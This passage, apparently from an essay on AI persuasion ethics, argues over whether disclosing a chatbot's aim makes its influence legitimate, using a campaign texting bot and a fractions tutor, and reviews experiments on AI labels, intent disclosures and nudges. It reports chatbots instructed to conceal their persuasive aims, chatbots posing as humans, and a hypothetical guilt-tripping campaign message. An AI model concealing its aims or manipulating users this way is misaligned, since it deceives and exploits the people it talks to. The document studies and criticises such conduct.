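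The Anthropic rule is stricter than the 1999 principle in one respect, because it treats the need for secrecy as a warning sign rather than an excuse. But neither norm requires operators to tell users anything. The OpenAI norm also concerns the model's own agenda, whereas in the voter's case the agenda is the campaign's. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which was instructed to conceal its aim, was an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra.

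Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that a disclosure of purpose can mislead, because the operator chooses what to report. They therefore want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. This seems feasible for the campaign's instructions. It would be much harder for a training aim, since an auditor would need the developer's records. If nobody chose the tendency, an auditor could inspect only the chatbot's behaviour.

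### A disclosure for the voter

A good disclosure should cover the aim, the reason for it, the method and who benefits, and it should come at the right time. The campaign chatbot could send this before it asks the voter anything:

> This is an AI program texting for the Yes campaign. The campaign wants more frequent buses and has instructed the program to persuade you to vote for the bus measure. The campaign's largest donor is the company that expects to run the buses. The program will give you facts in favour of the measure and leave out most of the arguments against it. It uses your replies to choose its next message and to give the campaign a score for how strongly you support it. You can reply WHY to any message to find out why you got it, or STOP to end the messages.

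If she replied WHY to the message about pensioners, she would get a second, more specific explanation:

> You wrote that your mother owns a house and lives on a small pension. We told you about the exemption because it addresses your worry about the tax.

Announcing the aim can work here because the campaign's best argument doesn't depend on hiding it. The exemption covers the voter's mother whether or not the voter knows why the chatbot mentioned it. The voter may well be less persuaded if she knows the aim, as participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment were, but she can still check the exemption and look up the arguments the chatbot left out.

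The first message has to come before the voter replies, since her first reply may already give the campaign something to use. But it is long for a text message, and a campaign might be tempted to put everything except the first sentence behind a link. Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people and found that short labels in the conversation held participants' attention, while participants rarely used a permanent panel with the full details. This supports leaving the explanation of each message until the voter asks for it. The first message itself should still state the campaign's aim and how it will use her replies, because she needs to know both before deciding whether to answer.

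The sentence about method is the hardest part of a disclosure to write truthfully. Unless a campaign has checked what its chatbot says, it cannot promise that the chatbot will give facts. If the campaign keeps a persuasion profile of the user, it would also have to disclose that the program records which kinds of message work on that person.

### A disclosure for Maya

Maya's tutor could show her this at the start of the lesson:

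> This is a computer program that your teacher chose to help you learn to add fractions. It uses your answers to guess which rules you are following, then picks questions that help you test them. Sometimes we won't tell you what a question is for until you have answered it. After that, you can tap "Why this question?" You and your teacher can both see what the program has guessed about you.

Once she has decided whether 2/5 is larger than 1/2, she could tap the button and read the rest:

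> You wrote that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. You may have added the tops and then the bottoms. We asked you to compare 2/5 with 1/2 because 2/5 is smaller, and adding 1/3 to 1/2 can't give a number smaller than 1/2.

Maya can see the first notice before she answers, because knowing that a program is meant to teach her fractions doesn't help her with any question. The second has to come after she answers, because seeing it earlier would leave her nothing to discover.

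Her learner model could also reveal the answer. If it shows "You may believe that denominators are added" as soon as she types 2/5, she has a strong hint before the next question appears. A tutor that discloses both its model and its aims should wait to display a new entry until she has answered the question that depends on it.

Repeated explanations could have a similar effect. After a few, Maya might learn that a question comparing two fractions means her last answer was wrong. The tutor can prevent this by sometimes asking such questions after a right answer.

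The notice names only Maya as a beneficiary, which is fine if the school pays a fixed price for the program. If the company earned more the longer pupils used the program, it would have a reason to make lessons slower than necessary. Maya's school and parents ought to know that, even if an explanation of the contract would mean little to her.

Her case suggests a narrower exception than the one Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed. Creators could delay explaining a particular step if they say in advance that they will sometimes do so, give the explanation while the person can still act on it, and use methods that still work after people have learned about them. The tutor meets these conditions; Maya, for example, can still change her answer after reading the explanation. My Secret Pal does not, because a child who had found out what the doll was for would be unlikely to confide in it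 again. The bus campaign's creators could not meet the conditions by promising an explanation after the election, because by then the voter could not change her vote.

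## Whether disclosure makes influence legitimate: the argument step by step

Good notices for Maya and the voter would take some trouble to write. The usual reason for taking it is the belief that a person who knows about an influence has no complaint against it. People tend to assume this without spelling out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Manipulation wrongs people because it is hidden.
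2. Disclosure removes the hiddenness.
3. A person who knows of an influence can judge it and resist it.
4. So disclosed influence is legitimate.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, even if all three premises are true. Suppose the voter's employer tells her to put a Yes sign in her garden or lose her job. He has hidden nothing, and she can judge the threat and refuse, but he still wrongs her. The conclusion follows only if "resist" means that she can refuse without suffering an unfair penalty, and if we also assume that nothing else about an open, resistible influence could wrong her.

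### What is wrong with hiding

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), who equate manipulation with hidden influence, give the best defence of premise 1. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they grant that online manipulation can damage people's economic interests, but argue that its deeper harm is to their autonomy, roughly their ability to decide for reasons of their own. Someone who gives in to a threat or is persuaded by a friend can explain why she acted. But a person under a hidden influence thinks a decision is entirely hers when it is partly someone else's, so her explanation of it would be incomplete.

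A person who knows about the influence can weigh it like any other fact. The three philosophers illustrate this with a man who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, his friends openly tempt him with fine martinis. In another, different friends secretly arrange for him to see articles about the calories in alcohol, and he decides not to drink. The philosophers hold that only the second group manipulates him, although it leads him to the better decision. Their view explains why people can resent discovering that someone has steered them for their own good, which is hard to explain if manipulation is wrong only when it does harm.

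The difficulty for premise 1 is influence that is open and still objectionable. Imagine that the campaign chatbot sends the voter this:

> This program will now try to make you feel guilty, because guilt has worked on voters like you. Your mother gave up a great deal for you. Are you going to leave her stranded at home to save a few dollars?

The chatbot discloses its aim and method in the message, but the message would still be nasty to send to someone with nothing to feel guilty about. Besides the teenager's nagging, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other open tactics, including peer pressure and threats to sulk. Some philosophers say manipulation requires only that the influencer could plausibly deny the intention, but this chatbot has announced its intention.

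On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, the campaign has coerced the voter if she can't resist the guilt. If she can resist it but gives in, she has acted for bad reasons, but the decision is still her own. Either way, the campaign hasn't manipulated her. This answer to such cases may save their definition of manipulation, but it doesn't save the argument for disclosure, which requires the message to be legitimate, not merely non-manipulative. If sending the message wrongs her, disclosure hasn't made the influence legitimate, whether the wrong is manipulation, coercion or cruelty.

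### Indifference and mistakes

In *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2023) argues that influence is manipulative if the influencer wants it to work but doesn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. In one of his examples, a politician puts "foreign-looking" people in an advertisement to stir up racial hatred, not to show voters a reason to support the politician. Manipulators need not wish anyone harm, as long as they are indifferent to whether people get good reasons.

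This fits the announced guilt trip well, because the campaign chose guilt for its effect, and announcing that doesn't change the motive. The result for the message about pensioners is more surprising. Suppose the exemption is real and covers the voter's mother, but the chatbot picked the message only because it raised support scores in tests. On the reading Klenk adopts, only the influencer's motives count, so the message is manipulative even though it happens to reveal a good reason. Another campaign could send her the same message in order to reveal that reason, and it would not be manipulating her.

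A chatbot may not have motives in the ordinary sense, but Klenk thinks we can instead ask what function or purpose explains its choice of method. He tentatively suggests that revealing reasons need not be the influencer's only or main aim, as long as the influencer would keep choosing methods that serve that aim in a range of circumstances. An auditor could test this by checking whether the campaign chatbot still chooses an informative message over a frightening one when the frightening one would win more votes.

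Klenk's definition probably covers too much. Someone who dresses up for a job interview chooses the suit for its effect, and the suit gives the employer little reason to expect good work. Klenk can accept this because he treats how bad a manipulation is as a separate question that depends partly on its consequences and on how vulnerable the person is. But then showing that an influence is manipulative doesn't show that it is illegitimate.

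In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle defined manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and an emotion should suit the situation. If the voter's mother drives everywhere and never takes the bus, a chatbot that gets the voter to picture her stranded at home produces a fear that doesn't suit the situation.

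Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whose standard counts. In Noggle's 1996 version, the influencer must be trying to produce a state that they themselves regard as faulty. A campaign manager who sincerely believed that the mother would be stranded would then be mistaken but not manipulative. Others use an objective standard, which seems better for chatbots because an auditor can check whether the mother needs the bus but may be unable to establish what, if anything, the program regards as faulty.

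Noggle extended the account in 2025 to cover pressure as well as trickery. He now argues that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can be either a faulty state of mind or a choice that goes against the person's own judgement. A parent who thinks her son shouldn't have a new phone, but buys him one to stop his nagging, makes the second kind of mistake. But if she reasonably decided that a quiet house was worth the price of a phone, she would be making no mistake, and the nagging would still be objectionable.

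Noggle's account implies that disclosure matters insofar as it prevents mistakes. If the voter reads that a program is trying to frighten her, and this makes her ask whether her mother really depends on buses, the disclosure has helped. If she reads it and still becomes unreasonably frightened, the campaign has manipulated her openly. If an influence induces no mistake, as with Maya's exercise, disclosure has nothing to prevent.

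The philosopher Sophie Gibert doubts that manipulation is a distinct wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she thinks wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right. For example, the bus campaign might lie to the voter or misuse something she told it in confidence. Telling the voter about the influence wouldn't give the campaign permission to do either.

Hiding still matters. Many mistakes last only until someone points them out, so a manipulator often has good reason to hide. The martini drinker's resentment also suggests that hiding can be a wrong in itself, at least among friends. But the announced guilt trip wrongs the voter without hiding anything, so premise 1 is true of some manipulation but doesn't work as a general explanation.

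### What an announcement uncovers

Premise 2 seems obvious, because disclosing something means no longer hiding it, but no disclosure covers everything about an influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum answer that people can decide competently without knowing everything, provided that their ordinary assumptions are right. A smoker who sees a graphic health warning on a cigarette packet can tell that the authorities want to discourage smoking, partly by disgusting her, and she doesn't need the psychology explained. But if alcohol companies had bribed officials to print the warnings in the hope that smokers would drink instead, her assumptions would be wrong and the influence would be hidden.

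This standard is sensible, and it requires disclosure to correct only the false assumptions that matter. It leaves open how specific the disclosure must be. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) considers this question for nudges, which influence choices by changing how options are presented, without removing any. His main example is a cafeteria that places healthy food where students are most likely to take it. He compares this with a government that splices subliminal images of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, assuming for the sake of argument that such images work.

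Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, accept the cafeteria but reject the subliminal images, even if the government announces that it uses them. Bovens explains the difference by distinguishing type interference transparency, where the government tells people that it uses a certain kind of influence, from token interference transparency, where people can recognise each instance. A student can see where the cafeteria has put the carrots, but a viewer can't see the images, even if she knows that the government uses them. She therefore couldn't tell if the government also spliced in advertisements for itself before an election.

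For Bovens, it is enough that a watchful person could work out the intention behind a particular nudge and object. He wants everyone to be able to do this, not only watchdogs with special equipment, so that people who never wanted the government to nudge them can protect themselves. He doesn't require a sign beside the food explaining its arrangement, because he expects nudges to work best when people are unaware of them.

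The two messages drafted for the campaign chatbot differ in the same way. The opening notice discloses a kind of influence, namely that the program uses the voter's replies to choose its next message, while the answer to WHY explains a particular instance. The notice alone would leave a lot hidden, because the voter sees only the message chosen for her, whereas a student in the cafeteria can see the whole counter. She may guess why the chatbot mentions pensioners just after she has mentioned her mother. But if it quotes her neighbours instead of economists because she tends to follow her neighbours, she has no other message to compare it with. In this respect, a tailored message is more like the subliminal images than the cafeteria.

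But explaining every instance of influence can be impractical. Ivanković and Engelen (2019), in *Nudging, Transparency, and Watchfulness*, think it would be absurd to attach a notice to every nudge, and point out that nobody expects this of laws or financial incentives. They treat Bovens's two kinds of transparency as the ends of a scale, because a government can disclose a nudge's goal, technique, timing or presumed mechanism in more or less detail. Impracticality is a weaker objection for chatbots, which can easily explain a message on request.

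Pelle Hansen's *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* offers a minimum for what the explanation should contain. Hansen counts a nudge as non-transparent if the people it affects can't work out who designed it, what it is for or how it works. A voter who could work out all this about each message would have few false assumptions left to correct. Premise 2 therefore holds for disclosures that are true and specific enough, but a general announcement often isn't specific enough.

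### Knowing about an influence and resisting it

The argument for premise 3 is that knowing about an influence gives a person options she wouldn't otherwise think of. A voter who knows that a campaign is texting her can discount its enthusiasm, look for the arguments it leaves out, or text STOP. If she thought the texts came from a neutral information service, she would have no particular reason to do any of this.

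But premise 3 is partly an empirical claim, which the experiments in the next section test. It assumes that the person reads the notice and remembers it when a message arrives a week later. It also assumes that she has time to find out whether the exemption covers her mother, and enough skill to understand the rules. Ivanković and Engelen, who defend a version of Bovens's standard, concede that it requires people to know more about nudging than they do now.

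In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas (2023) doubt that most people could easily recognise a nudge. Many don't know how defaults and framing affect choices. Even someone who knows this and notices a pre-ticked box on a form may not be able to tell whether anyone put it there to influence her.

Premise 3 also equates the ability to judge an influence with the ability to resist it. De Marco and Douglas discuss Yashar Saghai's account, on which a person can easily resist a nudge only if she can become aware of the pressure, can inhibit the impulse it triggers, and isn't in circumstances that make either of these much harder. Disclosure makes her aware of the pressure, but it may not help her inhibit the impulse or change her circumstances. A tired voter who knows exactly why the chatbot mentioned her mother may still be too worried to think clearly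 about the bus tax.

De Marco and Douglas argue that people don't need to be aware of an influence to resist it easily. They imagine a company boss, Giovanni, who wants his staff to buy expensive, unhealthy snacks and secretly has the cafeteria place them at eye level. Jacob, who has avoided such food for years, looks for something healthier. Liliana is tempted, but she reminds herself of her diet and leaves the snacks behind. Both resist easily, although neither knows about Giovanni's plan.

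One could object that Jacob and Liliana don't resist the nudge, because they never intend to defy it. De Marco and Douglas reply that resistance in this narrower sense has little moral importance. Suppose a nudge towards healthy food affects someone only slightly, and she easily chooses the unhealthy food she would have picked anyway. It is hard to believe that the nudge wrongs her because she couldn't have intended to defy it. Their reply seems right, so keeping a nudge secret doesn't always make it hard to resist.

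Knowing about an influence can even make it harder to resist. If an employer enrols staff in a pension plan by default and explains that the aim is to raise their savings, some may take the default as expert advice and be less inclined to opt out. A later section covers how disclosure can itself persuade.

Premise 3 also affects who gets blamed. Klenk worries that if awareness is enough to end manipulation, efforts to prevent it may focus on educating victims instead of disciplining manipulators. The bus campaign could point to its notice and tell a frightened voter that she should have known better. That would be unfair if she lacked the time or skill to use the notice. Premise 3 should therefore be limited to the claim that disclosure helps some people judge and resist some influences.

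### Influence that needs no announcement

Disclosure might still be necessary for legitimate influence, even if it isn't sufficient. Suppose Maya's teacher looks at her answer of 2/5 and asks, "If you start with a half and add something, can you end up with less than a half?" This is a leading question, and the teacher doesn't say where it leads. Or suppose a friend tells the voter, truthfully, that the new bus line would halve her mother's journey to hospital. The friend hopes to convince her but doesn't say so.

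Neither the teacher nor the friend seems to wrong anyone. If that is right, people can influence each other legitimately without announcing it.

Someone who thinks disclosure is necessary could reply that nothing is hidden in these cases. Maya knows that teachers ask questions in order to teach, and the voter knows that people who argue for something usually hope to convince. This is a fair point, but it changes the requirement from telling people about an influence to not relying on their false assumptions about it.

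If the bus company is paying the friend, the friend should tell the voter, who would naturally assume that her friend has no financial interest in her vote. If the friend is unpaid but pretends not to care how she votes, the voter can object to the pretence, but the point about the hospital is just as good and she can still rely on it.

Where a question leads also matters. A teacher who asked, "You add the bottoms too, don't you?" would be using Maya's trust to lead her to a wrong answer. The question about the half is legitimate largely because Maya can check the answer herself.

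Emergencies are less convincing as counterexamples. Ivanković and Engelen would allow a government to paint fake potholes before a dangerous bend without telling drivers, because lives are at stake. They accept that such a nudge may wrong people to some extent and still be justified overall. If the potholes do wrong drivers, the example shows only that influence can be justified even when it is illegitimate.

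### The publicity test

An alternative to telling people about every influence is to ask whether the influencer could defend it openly. Thaler and Sunstein take this test from the philosopher John Rawls. In their version, as De Marco and Douglas report, a government may not choose a policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its citizens. Anthropic has a similar test for an AI system, a rule of thumb about influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

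The test is hypothetical, so an influencer can pass it without telling anyone anything. The table compares it with actually telling the person beforehand.

| Influence | Could the influencer defend it openly? | What would telling the person beforehand change? |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's leading question | Yes. | It might give away the answer. |
| The unpaid friend's argument about the hospital | Yes. | Very little, because the voter can already guess the friend's hope. |
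| The message about a real exemption for pensioners | Yes, if the campaign chose it to inform her. | She could look for the arguments it leaves out. |
| The message meant to cause undeserved guilt | The campaign could admit to it, but hardly justify it. | She might resist, but would still have a complaint. |
| Subliminal images of carrot-eaters | Perhaps, as a way to improve public health. | She would know about the images in general, but couldn't spot any of them. |
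| My Secret Pal, the doll that reports to parents | To parents, perhaps, but not to the children. | Few children would confide in it. |

The publicity test works better for the teacher and the friend because it doesn't require announcements that would be pointless or would spoil the lesson. It also requires influencers to think about their methods before using them. But it doesn't help the person being influenced. A voter can't judge a message any better just because the campaign would be willing to defend it if asked. The test therefore can't replace disclosure in premise 3.

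The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch hold government nudges to a stricter standard than the publicity test. De Marco and Douglas quote their view that a government should actually inform people of its efforts to shape their choices, even if this makes those efforts less effective. This standard seems too strict for the teacher, who has a good reason to wait until the pupil has answered, but right for the bus campaign, because the voter can't protect herself from the campaign without knowing what it is doing.

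The test's result also depends on whom the influencer has to convince and how much detail the defence must include. The makers of My Secret Pal might persuade parents that the doll keeps children safe, but the doll deceives the children, not the parents. The bus campaign could easily defend "responding to voters' concerns", but would find it much harder to tell this voter, "We frightened you about your mother because fear works on you." A useful version of the test would require the influencer to defend the particular method to the person it influences.

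Even then, willingness to defend a method doesn't make the defence a good one. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, argue that a nudge can satisfy Rawls's principle and still be unacceptable. A shameless campaign, for example, might be willing to defend its guilt trips in public. One could also require a defence that the voter could reasonably accept, but then her reasons for accepting or rejecting it would determine whether the influence was legitimate, and publicity would only have revealed those reasons.

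### The version of the argument that survives

The original argument fails, but a weaker version survives these objections:

1. An influence can wrong a person by relying on her false assumptions about who is behind it, what it is for or how it works.
2. A disclosure can correct those assumptions if it is true, specific enough and early enough for her to use.
3. If she understands the disclosure, has the time and skill to act on it, and can refuse at no unfair cost, she can no longer complain that the influence relies on those assumptions.
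4. So disclosure can remove one complaint against an influence, and the influence is legitimate if she has no other.

This version requires disclosure from the friend paid by the bus company, but not from the teacher or the unpaid friend, because those two don't rely on a false assumption. It also allows for complaints that disclosure can't answer, such as that a message is cruel, that it makes her dwell on something irrelevant, or that she never agreed to the conversation. The section on consent discusses the last of these.

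If the campaign tells the voter what it is doing and then sends her accurate information about an exemption that covers her mother, she may have no complaint left.

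## Experiments on whether disclosure weakens influence

Researchers can test whether people resist an influence once they know about it by disclosing it to some people and not to others, then comparing how much each group's views or behavior change. Disclosure halved the effect in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but that result is unusual. Telling people about a nudge, or only that a chatbot is an AI, has usually made little difference.

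### Two reasons to expect resistance

In 1994 the marketing researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed that people reinterpret a message once they recognise the persuasive tactic behind it. This awareness is called persuasion knowledge. The voter might first read the message about pensioners as helpful information. If she then learns that a campaign's program chose it because of what she wrote about her mother, she may wonder what the program left out. Persuasion knowledge should therefore lead people to counterargue, which means to look for flaws in a message and think of evidence against it.

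The psychologist Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance predicts resistance for another reason. People who feel someone is threatening their freedom to decide become irritated and argue against whatever that person wants. A voter might turn against the bus measure because she dislikes the pressure, even if she has no doubts about the exemption.

Both theories predict counterarguing, but reactance theory also predicts anger. The difference matters for legitimacy because a voter who checks the exemption more carefully is judging the influence, whereas one who is merely annoyed may reject a good argument as readily as a bad one.

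Disclosure is also unlikely to have much effect when the persuasive intent is already obvious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research on sponsored Facebook posts to support this.

### Three levels of disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in July 2026 with 1,500 participants. Each participant rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, talked with the chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again. The researchers chose policies on which chatbots had been fairly persuasive in an earlier study, so that there would be an effect for disclosure to weaken. The chatbot wasn't told which disclosure a participant had seen, so it couldn't adapt its arguments to it.

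| | No disclosure | AI label | AI label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy, in points | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Participants who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Feeling of having been deceived (1 to 7) | 1.78 | 1.74 | 2.02 |
| Chatbot's factual claims rated accurate | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

The AI label made almost no difference. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated its effect at 0.06 points after adjusting for the policy and participants' starting attitudes, and their data make an effect of more than about two points in either direction unlikely. Intent disclosure reduced the shift by nearly seven points compared with either of the other groups. They estimated a reduction for all 60 policies, but their method pulls each policy's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

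Only 79% of the participants who saw the intent disclosure remembered it afterwards. If the disclosure affected only those who remembered it, it reduced their shift by about 8.6 points.

The other measures fit persuasion knowledge better than reactance. Compared with participants who saw only the AI label, those who saw the intent disclosure scored 0.71 points higher on a seven-point scale of awareness that the bot was trying to persuade them. They also scored 0.62 points higher on perceived manipulation and 0.49 points higher on counterarguing. Anger stayed near the bottom of its scale in every group and did not rise significantly.

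These answers don't prove that counterarguing caused the smaller shift, because participants gave them after rating the policy for the second time. Someone who hadn't changed her mind might have described herself as critical to explain why. The chats are better evidence, since participants wrote them before the second rating. Participants who received the intent disclosure were about twice as likely to use a phrase such as "not convinced" or "I doubt".

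Participants who saw the intent disclosure also found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable, by 0.34 points out of seven. They scored 0.35 points higher on a scale of penalties for the sponsor, which included agreeing that such an organisation is untrustworthy and that the public should hold it accountable. The AI label had no such effect. A campaign that expects to lose both persuasive power and goodwill has little reason to disclose its intent voluntarily.

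### A card with a damaging detail

The disclosure card quoted the chatbot's orders to hide its aim, which are evidence of bad faith. A participant who would have accepted a persuasive chatbot might still have objected to its secrecy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the aim, the method and the concealment. A campaign that gave the voter the notice drafted earlier would have no concealment to disclose, so it might lose less than half of its influence. Secrecy may also explain much of the penalty on the sponsor.

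Participants read the disclosure on the survey platform, in a highlighted box that began with the word "Important". They probably took it as the researchers' warning about the chatbot, while the chatbot talked to them as if it had no aim. Voters might react differently to a campaign that disclosed its own intent, perhaps giving it some credit for honesty.

A warning from researchers could also have affected what participants reported. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change her opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded. The extra disagreement in the chats suggests that this reluctance isn't the whole explanation, but most participants never openly disagreed.

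Each participant had only one conversation. The voter would receive messages for weeks, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that people might get used to such a disclosure. The experiment might, however, have found a larger effect if people could have left at once. Participants had to complete two rounds of chat, whereas a voter could read the notice and immediately text STOP.

The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people respond to information about a chatbot's purpose, but much weaker evidence of how much a campaign's own notice would reduce the campaign's influence.

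### Telling people that it is an AI

Other experiments also found that AI labels make little difference. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and a third group nothing about the author.

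Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. With the AI label, it rose 0.11 points more than with no label and 1.04 points less than with the human label. Neither difference was significant. The word "expert" may have helped the AI label by making it an endorsement of the author as well as a disclosure. The four policies were little known and not very divisive, so participants had few firm opinions to defend.

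In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue against a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that the participant held. They introduced the chatbot as either an AI or an "expert". Participants' confidence fell by about ten points for conspiracy theories and five for other beliefs, with no significant difference between the two introductions. The comparison is imperfect because only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human afterwards, and 21% suspected an AI.

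Such results are easy to understand if people already know that they are talking to an AI, because a label then adds no information. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% of participants who saw no label correctly answered that they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% falsely remembered seeing one.

Disclosing that a chatbot was an AI weakened its influence in an experiment on COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that their partner was an AI and misled others into thinking it was a person, such as a journalist. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 7 points among participants who were told the truth and 13 among those who were misled. Participants who were told the truth also found their partner less neutral and more threatening to their freedom. Ballot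 and colleagues had expected disclosure to strengthen the chatbot's influence, because they thought people would feel less need to defend themselves against a machine.

The gap may be smaller than it looks because Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. These people resembled the others on most measures, but they may have been harder to persuade of anything, and the study did not exclude equally suspicious people from the AI group. The study also compared an AI label with a false human label. Estimating the effect of a labelling law would require comparing the AI label with what people would assume without it.

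Earlier research was similarly mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a human. In another, the label had little effect when the message suited the reader's personality.

### Warnings about tailoring and bias

A disclosure can also reveal that someone has tailored a message to its reader. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of such disclosures, with between 432 and 669 participants each. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure how open each participant was to new experiences, and selected real political advertisements from Facebook to match. Some of the matching advertisements appeared behind a pop-up,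 which in two of the studies warned that the advertisement seemed "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

On a five-point scale of persuasiveness, participants rated matching advertisements 0.15 to 0.22 points higher than non-matching ones. The pop-up reduced the ratings by 0.03 points in the first two studies and 0.06 in the third, and only the last reduction was statistically significant.

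Carrella and colleagues conclude that the pop-ups had no meaningful effect, but they treated any change of up to 0.126 points as negligible, and that is more than half of the advantage that matching produced. In the third study, the pop-up removed over a third of that advantage. The studies show that the pop-ups left most of the advantage in place, but don't rule out that they reduced it.

Participants' ratings may also be a poor guide to whether the advertisements changed their minds, since someone can find an advertisement well written and still keep her opinion. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. Before they knew this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had these signals. After the experimenter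 told them, the difference shrank to 0.33 points, yet their opinions moved towards the chatbot's position about as much as before. The sample is tiny, and the disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or boredom could explain the lower ratings.

A warning about political bias had a clearer effect. In DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. One version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

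On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points among participants who saw no warning and by 0.86 among those who saw the warning with the photograph, so the warning reduced the effect by 28%. Participants who saw it wrote more in the chat, argued more, and showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot or losing interest. This resembles the counterarguing in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, although this warning concerned the chatbot's political leanings, not its instructions to persuade.

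### Nudges in the open

The findings on nudges are different. To test Bovens's idea that nudges work best unnoticed, researchers have mostly used defaults, such as a pre-ticked box that signs participants up for a few extra survey questions. They tell some participants about the default and check whether those participants are less likely to accept it.

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined 117 comparisons of disclosed and undisclosed nudges from 23 publications. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more, by 0.12 standard deviations. If half of the participants followed an undisclosed nudge, this difference would mean that about 55% followed a disclosed one. Disclosure had no clear effect on attitudes, such as how people felt about the nudge or whoever was behind it.

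The finding that disclosure did not weaken nudges is more secure than the finding that it helped. Smaller studies tended to report larger gains, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results. When Bruns and colleagues corrected for this, two of their methods reduced the gain to about zero, but another raised it to 0.40 standard deviations. In the experiments that included a group with no nudge, disclosed and undisclosed nudges worked about equally well. Both findings are mainly about defaults, which account for 103 of the 117 comparisons.

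In *Transparency and nudging*, Michaelsen (2024) reviewed much of the same research and likewise found that disclosure rarely makes nudges less effective. He lists one exception among the experiments on defaults with real consequences. In Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög (2021), disclosing the default reduced the share of participants who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. He also mentions two drops in other kinds of experiment, where disclosure made people less likely to accept luxury fittings in an imaginary apartment purchase and less likely to follow the crowd into a risky lottery.

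Michaelsen doubts that these experiments settle the question, partly because many participants may not have understood the disclosures. In several studies, about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about what they had read. In two others, about a third of participants noticed a pre-selected option without a disclosure, and almost 60% noticed it with one. In another study, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out. If people who receive a disclosure know little more than people who don't, we would expect the two groups to behave similarly. The experiments measure the effect of informing people about a nudge, which is not quite the same as the effect of their being aware of it.

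The disclosures also differ so much in content that they are hard to compare. One review counted nine things that researchers had disclosed, and some messages omitted the nudge's aim or even the fact that there was a nudge. Disclosure can itself influence people. In one experiment, the disclosure alone changed people's choices slightly more than the default did.

Another problem is that in most experiments with real consequences, the researchers set the default and often benefit when participants accept it. Participants recruited online also need the researchers to approve their work before they are paid. One disclosure told participants that by complying "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Participants who complied may have been trying to please the researchers.

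Michaelsen adds that the experiments are too similar, since they involve low stakes and almost always use a written message about a default. In surveys, people say they prefer transparent nudges, but the surveys often compare different policies, such as registering everyone as an organ donor by default and giving people information about registering. People who prefer the second may care about something other than transparency.

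### Why the results differ

One explanation for the contrast between chatbots and nudges is that disclosure weakens influence only when people learn something new from it. This fits the failure of AI labels well, and the exception in Ballot and colleagues' experiment, where the alternative was to believe that the partner was human. It may also explain some of the findings on defaults, since many people notice a pre-ticked box anyway. But new information isn't enough by itself, because participants in Carrella and colleagues' studies probably learned something new from the pop-ups, which still had little effect.

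It is also unclear how much participants learned from the intent disclosure. Those who hadn't seen it still scored about 4.6 out of 7 on awareness that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They were less likely to guess that it had instructions to keep this secret.

People may also resist more when they think the influencer's interests conflict with their own. They would then have little reason to resist a default that helps a charity or saves energy. The best evidence comes from DiGiuseppe and Robison, who warned another group that AI systems can be biased but didn't say in which direction. That group changed their minds significantly more than participants who read that the bias ran against their own party. The imaginary apartment experiment also fits this explanation, because disclosure put people off luxury fittings but not environmentally friendly ones. The 2021 charity experiment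 doesn't fit, unless participants saw the charity as competing with them for their 50 cents.

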